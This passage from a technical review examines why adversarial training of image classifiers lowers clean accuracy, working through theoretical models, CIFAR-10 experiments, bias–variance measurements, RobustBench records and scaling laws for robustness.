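Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, challenge the idea that more data always help. They also use two Gaussian classes, but with a linear loss, −y(w·x), and weights limited to the range from −W to W. The effect of more examples on the adversarially trained model's clean loss depends on the attack radius ε. If the attack is weak, the loss falls steadily. If the attack is slightly weaker than the class means, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. If the attack is at least as strong as the means, the loss eventually rises with every further example.

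The strong case can be explained with one coordinate whose mean μ is smaller than ε. The most robust weight is then zero, although the coordinate is useful on clean inputs. In a small sample, the observed mean u may exceed ε by chance, and training then keeps the useful weight. With more data, u settles near μ and training sets the weight to zero. Robustness and clean accuracy conflict at the population level here, so more data increase the clean loss by bringing the model closer to the robust solution.

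The middle case rests on a mistake in the derivation. The average adversarial loss of a weight w is −wu + ε|w|. If u is between −ε and ε, this is smallest at w = 0. The formula in the proof instead sets w to its largest permitted size, with the sign opposite to u, which has a higher loss than zero. For μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, the two choices give these clean losses:

| Training examples | Formula in the proof | True minimiser |
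|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 10 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 |

The double descent disappears from this model with the true minimiser, because the loss falls steadily whenever ε is smaller than μ, but the strong case remains. Min and colleagues also simulated a classifier that compares a single number with a threshold, and counted its mistakes. Its error again rose and then fell for attacks slightly weaker than the class means, so other models may well have a middle case.

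In another constructed example, more data always increase the number of mistakes if the attack is strong enough. The data are pairs of points, one from each class, that lie a distance μ above and below a horizontal axis. If ε is greater than 2μ, protecting a training point pushes the boundary past its partner, so the model misclassifies the partner. Each new pair in the training set adds another mistake. If ε is smaller than 2μ, the error is zero for every sample size. The harm again requires an attack that can turn one class into the other, which a consistent perturbation never does.

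### When adversarial training also lowers robust accuracy

In the cases so far, adversarial training has at least added some robustness, but Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that it can fail to do even that when there are few examples. In their data model, one coordinate equals +a for one class and −a for the other, and the remaining d − 1 are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the useful coordinate, and by less than a, so that coordinate's sign always identifies the class. A classifier that uses only this sign is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

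When there are fewer training examples than noise coordinates, a classifier can also separate the training data using the noise. Adversarial training moves the two classes closer together in the useful coordinate but leaves the noise coordinates unchanged. The largest-margin classifier then puts less weight on the useful coordinate, since that weight is proportional to a − ε, and relies more on noise that doesn't help classify new inputs.

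For noise with standard deviation 1 and an evaluation radius r, the robust error is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(a-\varepsilon)(a-r)}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right)$$

The error rises with the training radius ε at every evaluation radius r below a, including r = 0. With a = 6, d = 1,000 and n = 50, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2% at r = 4.5. Adversarial training with ε = 4.5 raises that error to about 31%, and raises the standard error, at r = 0, from almost zero to about 2%.

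The noise coordinates that happen to separate the classes differ from one training set to another. Averaging classifiers trained on different sets would cancel much of the effect of these coordinates, so a large part of this harm should appear as variance. But bias was the larger term in Yu and colleagues' image networks, which suggests that this mechanism is not the main cause of the networks' lost accuracy.

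Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in pictures of birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training increased the robust error when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. In the first version of the paper (2022), the change from harm to benefit comes at about 200 images. With 20 training images, attacks changed slightly fewer predictions after adversarial training, but the standard error rose enough to increase the robust error overall. Early stopping did not prevent this increase. On CIFAR-10, they found the same pattern when the attacker could cover a 2 × 2 square of pixels.

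Unlike the usual attacks, which slightly change every pixel, these attacks are visible and directly target the object the network has to recognise. At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset clearly raises robust accuracy, so the result is a reason to avoid adversarial training with certain attacks and very few images, not adversarial training in general.

### Does the gap close?

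The most direct way to separate a shortage of data from a population-level conflict is to train ordinary and adversarial models on more and more examples and compare their standard errors. The gap should approach zero if the shortage is responsible and settle at a positive value if there is a conflict. The training radius has to stay the same throughout. The network also has to be large enough to fit the attacked images at every sample size, because limited capacity could otherwise keep the gap open even when the data contain no conflict.

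Raghunathan and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10, with training sets from 1,250 to 50,000 images and small ℓ∞ radii. All their networks fitted almost all of their attacked training images. The gap was largest for the smallest training sets and shrank as they grew, as the shortage explanation predicts. At the full 50,000 images, it was still about 1.9 percentage points for a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 points for 1/255. Each result averages only two runs, and the experiment does not include the usual radius of 8/255, where the network was too small to fit the attacked training images.

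Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it only as the training sets grew. They used ℓ2 attacks, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues used ℓ∞ attacks and included clean images in the loss. Either difference could matter. The dataset may well matter too, because a network could benefit from regularisation on one dataset but lose accuracy from fitting perturbed points on another. Neither set of curves extends far enough to show the gap's eventual size.

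Schmidt and colleagues plot accuracy for much larger training sets, including one of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. Standard accuracy on the house numbers levelled off long before robust accuracy did, which supports their claim that robustness needs more data. But each point on their curves shows the best network over all training radii, and the best standard accuracy usually came from ordinary training. The curves therefore do not show how much adversarial training at a fixed radius lowers standard accuracy.

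The 4.6 points that remain after robust self-training at 8/255 do not prove a conflict either. The ordinary model that labelled the extra images misclassifies about one test image in twenty, and half a million images may still be too few. Repeating split-and-retrain at several training-set sizes would be more informative than measuring accuracy alone. If the loss comes from a shortage of data, the extra bias from adversarial training should shrink as the sets grow, whereas some of it should remain if there is a population-level conflict.

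## Classes that are far apart and classifiers that are flexible enough

A shortage of data can explain the accuracy loss only if some classifier is both accurate and robust, because otherwise there would be no such classifier for more data to help find. Raghunathan and colleagues point to human vision as evidence that one exists for photographs. Distances between images provide evidence that does not depend on human vision. If pictures of different classes always differ by more than an attacker can change, no attack can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

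### How far apart the images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who measured variance in networks of different widths.) The factor of two keeps the balls of radius r around the two examples from overlapping. They searched four image datasets for the closest pair with different labels, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1:

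| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual attack radius. On CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by 54 out of 255 in at least one colour value, while an attack at that radius changes each value by at most eight. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few training images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

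### A classifier made from distances

For separated classes, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues construct a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It gives each class i a score,

$$f_i(x)=\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\ \text{class } i\big)$$

and picks the class with the lowest score. The distance runs to the nearest possible member of the class.

A picture of a cat has a cat score of 0, and all its other scores are at least 2, because every other class is at least 2r away. Moving the picture by less than r changes its distance to any class by less than r, so each score changes by less than 1. The cat score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction does not change. The scores change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, a property called local Lipschitzness.

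Nobody can compute these scores for photographs, because doing so requires every possible member of each class. To check that a real network could at least represent such a function, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 100.00% of the clean test images and 99.99% of the attacked ones. A standard architecture can therefore be accurate and robust around these 60,000 images. The experiment does not show how well the network would classify images outside its training set.

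### What distances between samples can prove

The proof assumes a gap between the classes themselves, but the table gives distances between samples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none.

However, samples in thousands of dimensions lie far apart even when their classes overlap completely. For example, a dataset could consist of 50,000 images of noise, with all 3,072 values in each image independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each label chosen by a coin toss. Two values differ by at most 0.9 with probability 0.99, so two images differ by at most 0.9 in every value with probability 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 10¹⁴. The chance that any pair among the 50,000 is that close is about one in 20,000. The sample is almost certainly well separated, yet no classifier can predict the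 labels of new images better than chance.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances between classes again. The smallest distances were 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both more than twice the usual radius of 0.031. The distances are larger with the real labels, so the classes do have some structure. But a dataset can pass the 2ε test even if its labels are unpredictable, so we can learn little from passing it about how accurate a robust classifier could be on new images.

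Separation also does not predict where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy most. The CIFAR-10 classes are more than twice as far apart as the SVHN classes, yet adversarial training at the same radius lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by only 4.2 on SVHN.

The proof also assumes that every image has one correct label and that no permitted perturbation changes it. But a blurred picture may look only slightly more like a cat than a dog, and a small perturbation might change a person's answer from cat to dog. Experiments on human errors under attack can test whether this happens. If it does, a robust classifier must keep its original answer even though it no longer fits the picture. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that label uncertainty, which the separation assumption excludes, limits how much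 robust accuracy any classifier can guarantee.

### Whether training finds the classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues considered two reasons why trained networks fall short of the classifier in their proof. The networks' outputs may change too quickly around each image, or the networks may fit their training images but do less well on new ones.

To measure how quickly the outputs change, they searched around each test image for the largest change in output relative to the change in input. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 426 after ordinary training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. Slowly changing outputs were not enough for robustness, though. A method that penalises the gradient of the loss averaged 29, but its accuracy under attack was only 21%, compared with 44% for adversarial training.

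The evidence for poor generalisation is stronger. The adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. On clean images, its accuracy was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing.

They then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network relies less on any one of them. The table gives accuracies in per cent, first without dropout and then with it. The attack was ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.031, and each figure comes from a single run.

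| Training method | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9 → 96.7 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 93.8 → 93.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Adversarial | 91.7 → 93.1 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 83.5 → 85.2 | 43.5 → 43.1 |
| Clean and attacked loss together | 92.4 → 95.2 | 51.4 → 55.2 | 83.9 → 85.5 | 41.8 → 40.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.8 → 93.5 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 84.5 → 84.7 | 48.6 → 52.3 |

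The third method is the supervised part of robust self-training, without unlabelled images. On SVHN, dropout cut its loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 to 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the loss was still 8.4 points with dropout, and accuracy under attack fell slightly. A stronger attack lowered the accuracies under attack, usually by one to five points, but did not change the conclusions.

A gap between training and test accuracy does not show whether the lost accuracy comes from bias or variance. Yu and colleagues set the robust interpolation threshold at 2% error on attacked training images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6.5% of these images, so it is somewhat past the threshold. If their pattern holds for this network, variance should be near its peak, and a method that mainly reduces variance should help a lot. Dropout recovered less than two of the ten lost points, which fits better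 with their finding that bias is the larger term. But dropout can also change bias, and nobody measured bias and variance separately for this network.

Even when a robust classifier exists, an ideal training method may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes problems in which enough examples would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm, which learns only from averages over the data, can find it. In the same problems, an accurate but non-robust classifier can be easy to find. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise warns that robustness is not necessarily learnable just because robust classifiers exist and ordinary learning works. In its counterexample, every problem in a family has a perfectly robust classifier, and a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate linear classifier.

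### When the conflict belongs to simple classifiers

A robust classifier may also be too complicated for the kind of model in use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proves that this can happen even when a classifier exists that is almost perfectly accurate and robust.

In Nakkiran's main example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of n features equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier that sums the features is extremely accurate when n is large, because the small advantages accumulate. But each feature has a mean of only 0.02y, so an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1/2 easily reverses the sign of the sum. (Nakkiran writes 0.01 instead of 0.02, a slip that does not affect the argument.) Random noise of the same size has little effect on accuracy.

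As in the binary example of Schmidt and colleagues, rounding each feature first undoes the attack, so a classifier that does this loses no accuracy. A linear classifier cannot round its inputs. It can only limit the damage by using fewer features, which costs accuracy. For classifiers that add up k of the features, the accuracies at ε = 1/2 are:

| Features used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
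|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 101 | 58.0% | below 0.01% |
| 40,001 | 99.997% | practically 0% |

Nakkiran proves a general bound for these classifiers, whose weights are all 0 or 1:

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

The exponent γ depends on ε but not on n. A classifier that uses k features makes a mistake whenever all k are wrong, so its standard error is at least 0.49ᵏ. It is correct under attack only if the sum of the features exceeds its expected value by a wide margin, which has a probability of at most exp(−k(ε − 0.02)²/2). Both bounds shrink exponentially in k, so robust accuracy is at most the standard error raised to the power γ. For ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, and a classifier with 1% standard error can have at most about 48% robust accuracy. The table shows that the true limit is much lower. For linear classifiers with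 arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proves only that the robust error cannot fall below a positive constant.

Rounding is an easy fix, so Nakkiran adds an example in which robustness requires far more computation. One feature reveals the label directly, but the attacker can erase it. The remaining features also determine the label, but through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the first feature, while a robust one has to compute the function. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no amount of computation recovers the lost accuracy, because the robust feature sometimes disagrees with the label. Nakkiran does not expect his hard function to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size could have the same effect.

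Networks trained on handwritten digits behave much as this account predicts. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES at β = 6. The smaller network reached 97.5% clean test accuracy with TRADES, compared with 99.2% with ordinary training. Its accuracy on the training images with TRADES was also only 97.5%, so it was underfitting rather than overfitting. The larger network lost no clean accuracy, reaching 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% with ordinary training.

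With unlimited data, accuracy lost through a lack of capacity is again bias, which agrees with the steady rise in bias on images. This explanation is harder to apply at small training radii, where networks fit nearly all their attacked training images but still lose accuracy on new ones. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) offers a possible answer by proving that, even for separated classes, low robust test error can require an exponentially larger network than low robust training error does. If the data have only k intrinsic dimensions, the required size is still exponential in k. A network could therefore be large enough to fit its attacked training images but much too small to be robust on new ones.

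More recent work examines how many parameters robustness requires. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies the number needed to fit separated points and a ball around each, and describes the difficulty in terms of the ball's radius relative to the separation of the data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a "law of robustness" for classifiers, according to which stable predictions require more parameters than fitting the data does. These results concern how many parameters a model needs and do not show that adding more will help. In the random-feature regressions of Hassani and Javanmard, adding features beyond some point increased the robust risk.

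### How far the best boundary moves

If limited complexity causes the conflict, the conflict should be small when the classifier is unrestricted. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study this case for two classes, allowing a classifier to assign any region of the input space to the first class. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the region with the lowest standard risk and the region with the lowest robust risk at training radius ε. This distance is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

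With unlimited data, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the most accurate boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. These bounds hold on any bounded part of the input space and for attacks in any norm, though the definition of smoothness depends on the norm. Earlier work by two of the same researchers had a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. That bound is nearly useless for images, because with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.999, while √ε is 0.1.

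Their two examples show where the powers of ε come from. An attacker can exploit inputs within ε of the boundary, so for small ε, adversarial training acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty of ε times the boundary's length. If the most accurate region is a disc, shrinking its radius by s reduces the penalty by order εs. It raises the ordinary error by only order s², because the two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary. The best s is therefore proportional to ε. If the region has a sharp corner, cutting off the tip to a depth s also reduces the penalty by order εs, but it removes a smaller area and raises the error by only order s³. The best s is then proportional to √ε.

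The same calculation gives a loss of accuracy of order ε² for the disc and ε^(3/2) for the corner. The result for the disc agrees with the bound of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues for Gaussian classes. In general, the loss depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and on how much likelier one class is than the other there, so the distance between the boundaries is not enough to measure it. For example, if inputs are spread evenly through a ball in 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of them lie in the outer 0.1% of its radius, and a tiny shift of the boundary could change the prediction for most inputs.

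The theorem also assumes conditions that separated classes violate. Inputs must occur everywhere with positive density, the densities of the two classes must vary continuously, and the difference between these densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Both classes therefore occur at the boundary and are equally likely there, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues assume an empty gap between the classes. The two results apply to different kinds of data, so they cannot directly support each other.

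For finite training sets, Morris and colleagues also assume that both classes occur throughout a bounded region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their proof requires about ε^(−1.5d) examples for the √ε bound and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for the ε bound. With ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, these are 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. They suspect that about ε^(−d) examples might be enough for smooth boundaries, but that would still be 10¹⁰ examples in this case. Flexible classifiers reduce the conflict at the population level but make the shortage of data much worse.

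### Data with few underlying dimensions

A classifier may need fewer training images than the pixel count suggests, because pixel values depend on one another. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST's 784-pixel digits vary in only about 14 dimensions and CIFAR-10's 3,072-value images in about 35.

In their model, each input is x = φ(Wz), where z is a short list of k hidden variables, W is a matrix that maps them to d values, one per pixel, and φ is an increasing function applied to each value. The label depends only on z. Let s be the smallest non-zero singular value of W, which measures how strongly the pixels respond to the combination of hidden variables that affects them least. They prove that if s grows fast enough with d, the classifier with the lowest standard risk also approaches the lowest possible robust risk, so the conflict between the two disappears in the limit.

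In the linear case, the classifier recovers z by combining many pixels, and a perturbation of Euclidean length ε moves the recovered z by at most ε/s. If W copies each of 35 hidden variables into about 88 pixels, s is about 9.4, so an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 moves z by at most about 0.05.

The usual ℓ∞ attacks, which have a fixed radius, are harder to weaken this way than ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can move all 88 copies by ε, which also moves the hidden variable by ε. Such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so s would have to grow faster than √d. This is impossible if pixel values keep a fixed range, because the total variation in the pixels then grows only in proportion to d.

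Javanmard and Mehrabi tested the theory on images from a model fitted to MNIST, for which they could compute the most accurate classifier exactly. The gap between that classifier's standard and robust risk vanished as the number of pixels grew relative to the number of hidden dimensions. They also proved that a form of adversarial training that does not use the hidden structure performs well on both risks in their setting. Other classifiers can have a robust risk well above their standard risk on the same data, so the structure alone does not make a trained model robust.

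### Changing the definition of robust error

Part of the conflict may come from the loss function. Adversarial training asks the model to give an attacked input the same class probabilities as the original. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the true probabilities may change slightly between the two points. Suppose a picture is a cat with probability 0.9, and a nearby picture is a cat with probability 0.6. A model that gives both correct probabilities has a Kullback-Leibler loss of 0.23 at the second picture, because the usual objective compares its prediction with 0.9. The true distribution is therefore not optimal under this objective, and training favours a model that is too smooth.

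They propose a self-consistent robust error, SCORE, which compares the prediction at each attacked point with the true probabilities at that point:

$$\mathrm{SCORE}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution, $p_\theta$ is the model and $D$ measures the difference between them. The true distribution now has a loss of zero and is both the most accurate and the most robust model. In the example with alternating stripes from Zhang and colleagues, the accurate classifier has a robust error of 100% but a SCORE of zero, because under the new definition the prediction should change when an attacker moves an input into a neighbouring stripe.

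Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot serve directly as a training loss. If D is a distance, the triangle inequality relates it to the usual robust loss R:

$$|R-C|\ \le\ \mathrm{SCORE}\ \le\ R+C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. Lowering R helps at first, but once R falls below C, lowering it further forces the lower bound on SCORE up. In a one-dimensional simulation with C of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at about this point. Pang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain robust overfitting.

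Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same throughout the ball. Under this assumption, the new definition, SCORE, counts exactly the same classification mistakes as the usual robust error. It can therefore remove the conflict between probabilities, which may account for some of the bias that comes from low confidence, but it leaves the measured loss of accuracy unexplained.

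Their experiments support this. They replaced the Kullback-Leibler loss with squared error, which the theory also supports, and limited very large loss values. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TRADES reached a clean accuracy of 83.8% instead of 81.5%, with almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (49.6% and 49.1%). For standard adversarial training, clean accuracy barely changed and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.2 points. The learning rate also differed, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement. Clean accuracy also remains more than ten points below the 95.1% that a ResNet-18 reached with ordinary training in Liu's comparison. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains with limited data, and expect it to disappear under SCORE only as the training set grows.

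## What moves the trade-off on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255

Most comparisons of adversarially trained networks use CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. New loss functions have usually changed standard accuracy in this setting by only two or three percentage points. Yu and colleagues measured bias and variance under four other changes: stopping training early, adding unlabelled images, starting from a pre-trained network, and widening the network.

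### Early stopping and robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* shows that adversarially trained networks tend to become less robust on new images if they train too long, a problem called robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can usually fit their training set almost perfectly without getting much worse on new images. With ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255 on CIFAR-10, keeping an earlier version of the network instead of the final one cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at the right time, produced networks as robust as those from the best methods then available.

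Liu gives figures for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs:

| Test images | Most robust version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| AutoAttack | 47.9% | 41.1% |

Training past the most robust point lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost seven points but raised accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points. Early stopping therefore improved robustness here but slightly increased the drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training.

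The decline began when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, first dropped. Smaller updates let a network fit finer details of its training images. When Liu also blanked out random parts of those images, the decline under AutoAttack shrank from 6.8 to 2.0 points.

Yu and colleagues stopped training at epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. Their networks had lower variance and slightly higher bias than fully trained ones. At small training radii, variance fell more than bias rose, so standard risk fell. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liu's accuracies, because squared loss can fall while the number of mistakes rises. Early stopping can't reduce standard risk much, because variance is the smaller term.

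The early-stopped networks also provide some of the best evidence that the variance peak depends on fitting the training set. They differed from the fully trained networks only in training time, but they stopped fitting their attacked training images at a smaller radius, and their variance also peaked at a smaller radius.

### Unlabelled images, pre-training and width

Since bias is the larger term, Yu and colleagues looked for changes that reduce it. They trained WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 in the standard way, with extra unlabelled images, with adversarial pre-training (starting from weights already adversarially trained elsewhere), and with both changes.

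The unlabelled images clearly lowered both bias and variance, while pre-training mainly lowered bias. The same held for adversarial bias and variance. Combining the unlabelled images with pre-training reduced bias further and lowered the error on clean images.

If the two networks in each comparison shared unlabelled images or starting weights, their predictions would be more alike and the measured variance would be too small. The bias estimate, which is the risk minus the variance, would then be too large. Sharing is therefore unlikely to explain the measured fall in bias.

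The effect of the unlabelled images on bias fits the shortage-of-data explanation but does not confirm it, because extra images help ordinary networks too.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of width by training 28-layer networks with width factors from 1 to 20, where the factor multiplies the number of channels per layer. They describe the result inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that increasing the width reduces variance but not bias. In the main discussion, they write only that bias improves marginally beyond a certain width. In the appendix, they write that bias falls steadily with width, while variance rises up to a factor of 4 and then barely changes. The appendix describes the plotted curves most directly, so it is probably the most reliable account.

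A width factor of 4 is also where the networks begin to fit their attacked training images at 8/255. WideResNet-28-10 is much wider, which suggests that its variance is still rising with the radius at this point. In very wide networks, variance fell again under ordinary training but levelled off here, so increasing the radius is only roughly analogous to narrowing the network.

Yu and colleagues expect deeper networks to lower bias more than wider ones, as they do in ordinary training, but did not test this.

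### The record since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the standard and robust accuracy of published networks. It tests them with AutoAttack, which it describes as a combination of white-box and black-box attacks. White-box attacks can use a network's internal values, while black-box attacks can use only its outputs.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) set a record. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) broke it. In April 2026 the 2024 network was still first on the leaderboard, which listed no newer work.

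For 2025 and 2026, the table therefore uses results from two papers that added no training images. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also lists RPAT, a competing method from 2025. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used A³, an adaptive version of AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is not exactly comparable with the rest.

| Network | Layers and width factor | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
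|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28, 10 | None | 94.8% | 0.0% | AutoAttack |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 34, 10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% | AutoAttack |
| TRADES, 2019 | 34, 10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% | AutoAttack |
| Robust self-training, 2019 | 28, 10 | Real, unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
| Early stopping, 2020 | 34, 20 | None | 85.3% | 53.4% | AutoAttack |
| Large network, 2020 | 70, 16 | None | 85.3% | 57.2% | AutoAttack |
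| Large network, 2020 | 70, 16 | Real | 91.1% | 65.9% | AutoAttack |
| Large network, 2021 | 70, 16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% | AutoAttack |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 70, 16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94, 16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| RPAT, 2025 | 18 layers | None | 82.3% | 50.8% | AutoAttack |
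| Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 18 layers | None | 82.8% | 51.7% | AutoAttack |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 28, 10 | None | 87.5% | 51.8% | AutoAttack |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 28, 10 | None | 87.1% | 55.9% | A³ |

From 2017 to 2024, standard accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. Extra training images account for much of this. The two large networks of 2020 come from the same paper and share an architecture, but the one trained with extra real images was 5.8 points more accurate on clean images and 8.7 points more accurate under attack. The leaderboard's most robust network trained without extra images, real or generated, reaches 58.1% robust accuracy, and its standard accuracy of 86.1% is below that of the 2017 network.

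Larger networks helped too. A 2021 paper reports results for four networks trained with one million generated images. An 18-layer network reached 83.5% on clean images and 56.7% under AutoAttack. WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.3% and 60.8%, and WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.5% and 64.3%. A 106-layer network of the same width as WideResNet-70-16 improved on it by less than half a point under AutoAttack and not at all on clean images.

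Two other entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one. Both have a standard accuracy of about 95.2%, and their robust accuracies are 69.7% and 68.1%. Compared with the 2023 network in the table, they are about two points more accurate on clean images and between one and three points less accurate under attack. They also use extra real data, so their results do not show how much combining the networks would achieve alone.

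A small gain in AutoAttack accuracy does not always mean that a network is more robust. One add-on to the 2024 network raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack designed to account for the add-on lowered accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's AutoAttack accuracy.

### Training on generated images

The generated images in the newer entries come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced an early diffusion model with a newer one that produces more realistic images. Their 70.7% robust accuracy was 4.6 points above the previous best without external datasets, and it also beat methods that had used such data.

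The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 63.4% under AutoAttack when trained with 100 million images from older generators, compared with 92.4% and 67.3% when trained with only 20 million from the newer model. The two papers may differ in other parts of their training, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

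In a rough comparison using Liu's recipe, accuracy on both clean and attacked images was higher with generated training images. A wide network trained without them reached 90.0% on clean images and 54.6% under AutoAttack, while a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million of them reached 92.3% and 62.0%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues used no external datasets, so any information about cats or ships in their generated images must come from the CIFAR-10 training set or the design of the generator. Adversarial training on the original images had evidently not made full use of that information. A population-level conflict between accuracy and robustness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole accuracy loss in the earlier networks, since the distribution of real images and the allowed attacks did not change.

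The internal representations of diffusion models may also be useful. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match these representations as well as the labels. It finds that the representations are partly robust and that matching them improves adversarial training consistently.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more images and larger networks would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with β = 5. In nearly all runs, the network saw each image only once.

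They measured image quality by FID, a score for how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones. Zero is a perfect match, and their generators ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. The law they fitted to the test loss, with simplified symbols, is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{b}}{D^{c}}+E\,(1+F)^{e}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and F the FID. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. The third stays however large N and D become, though better images reduce it.

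Image quality also affects how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and more training images. With the worst generator, ten times as much computation should go into a network about 5.4 times larger and a training set about 1.9 times larger. With one of the best, the factors are about 3.6 and 2.7. The training set should grow less with the worst generator because its images are less useful.

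These rules let Bartoldson and colleagues match the previous record with 20% less training computation. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the fitted law, even with unlimited images of perfect quality, reaching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

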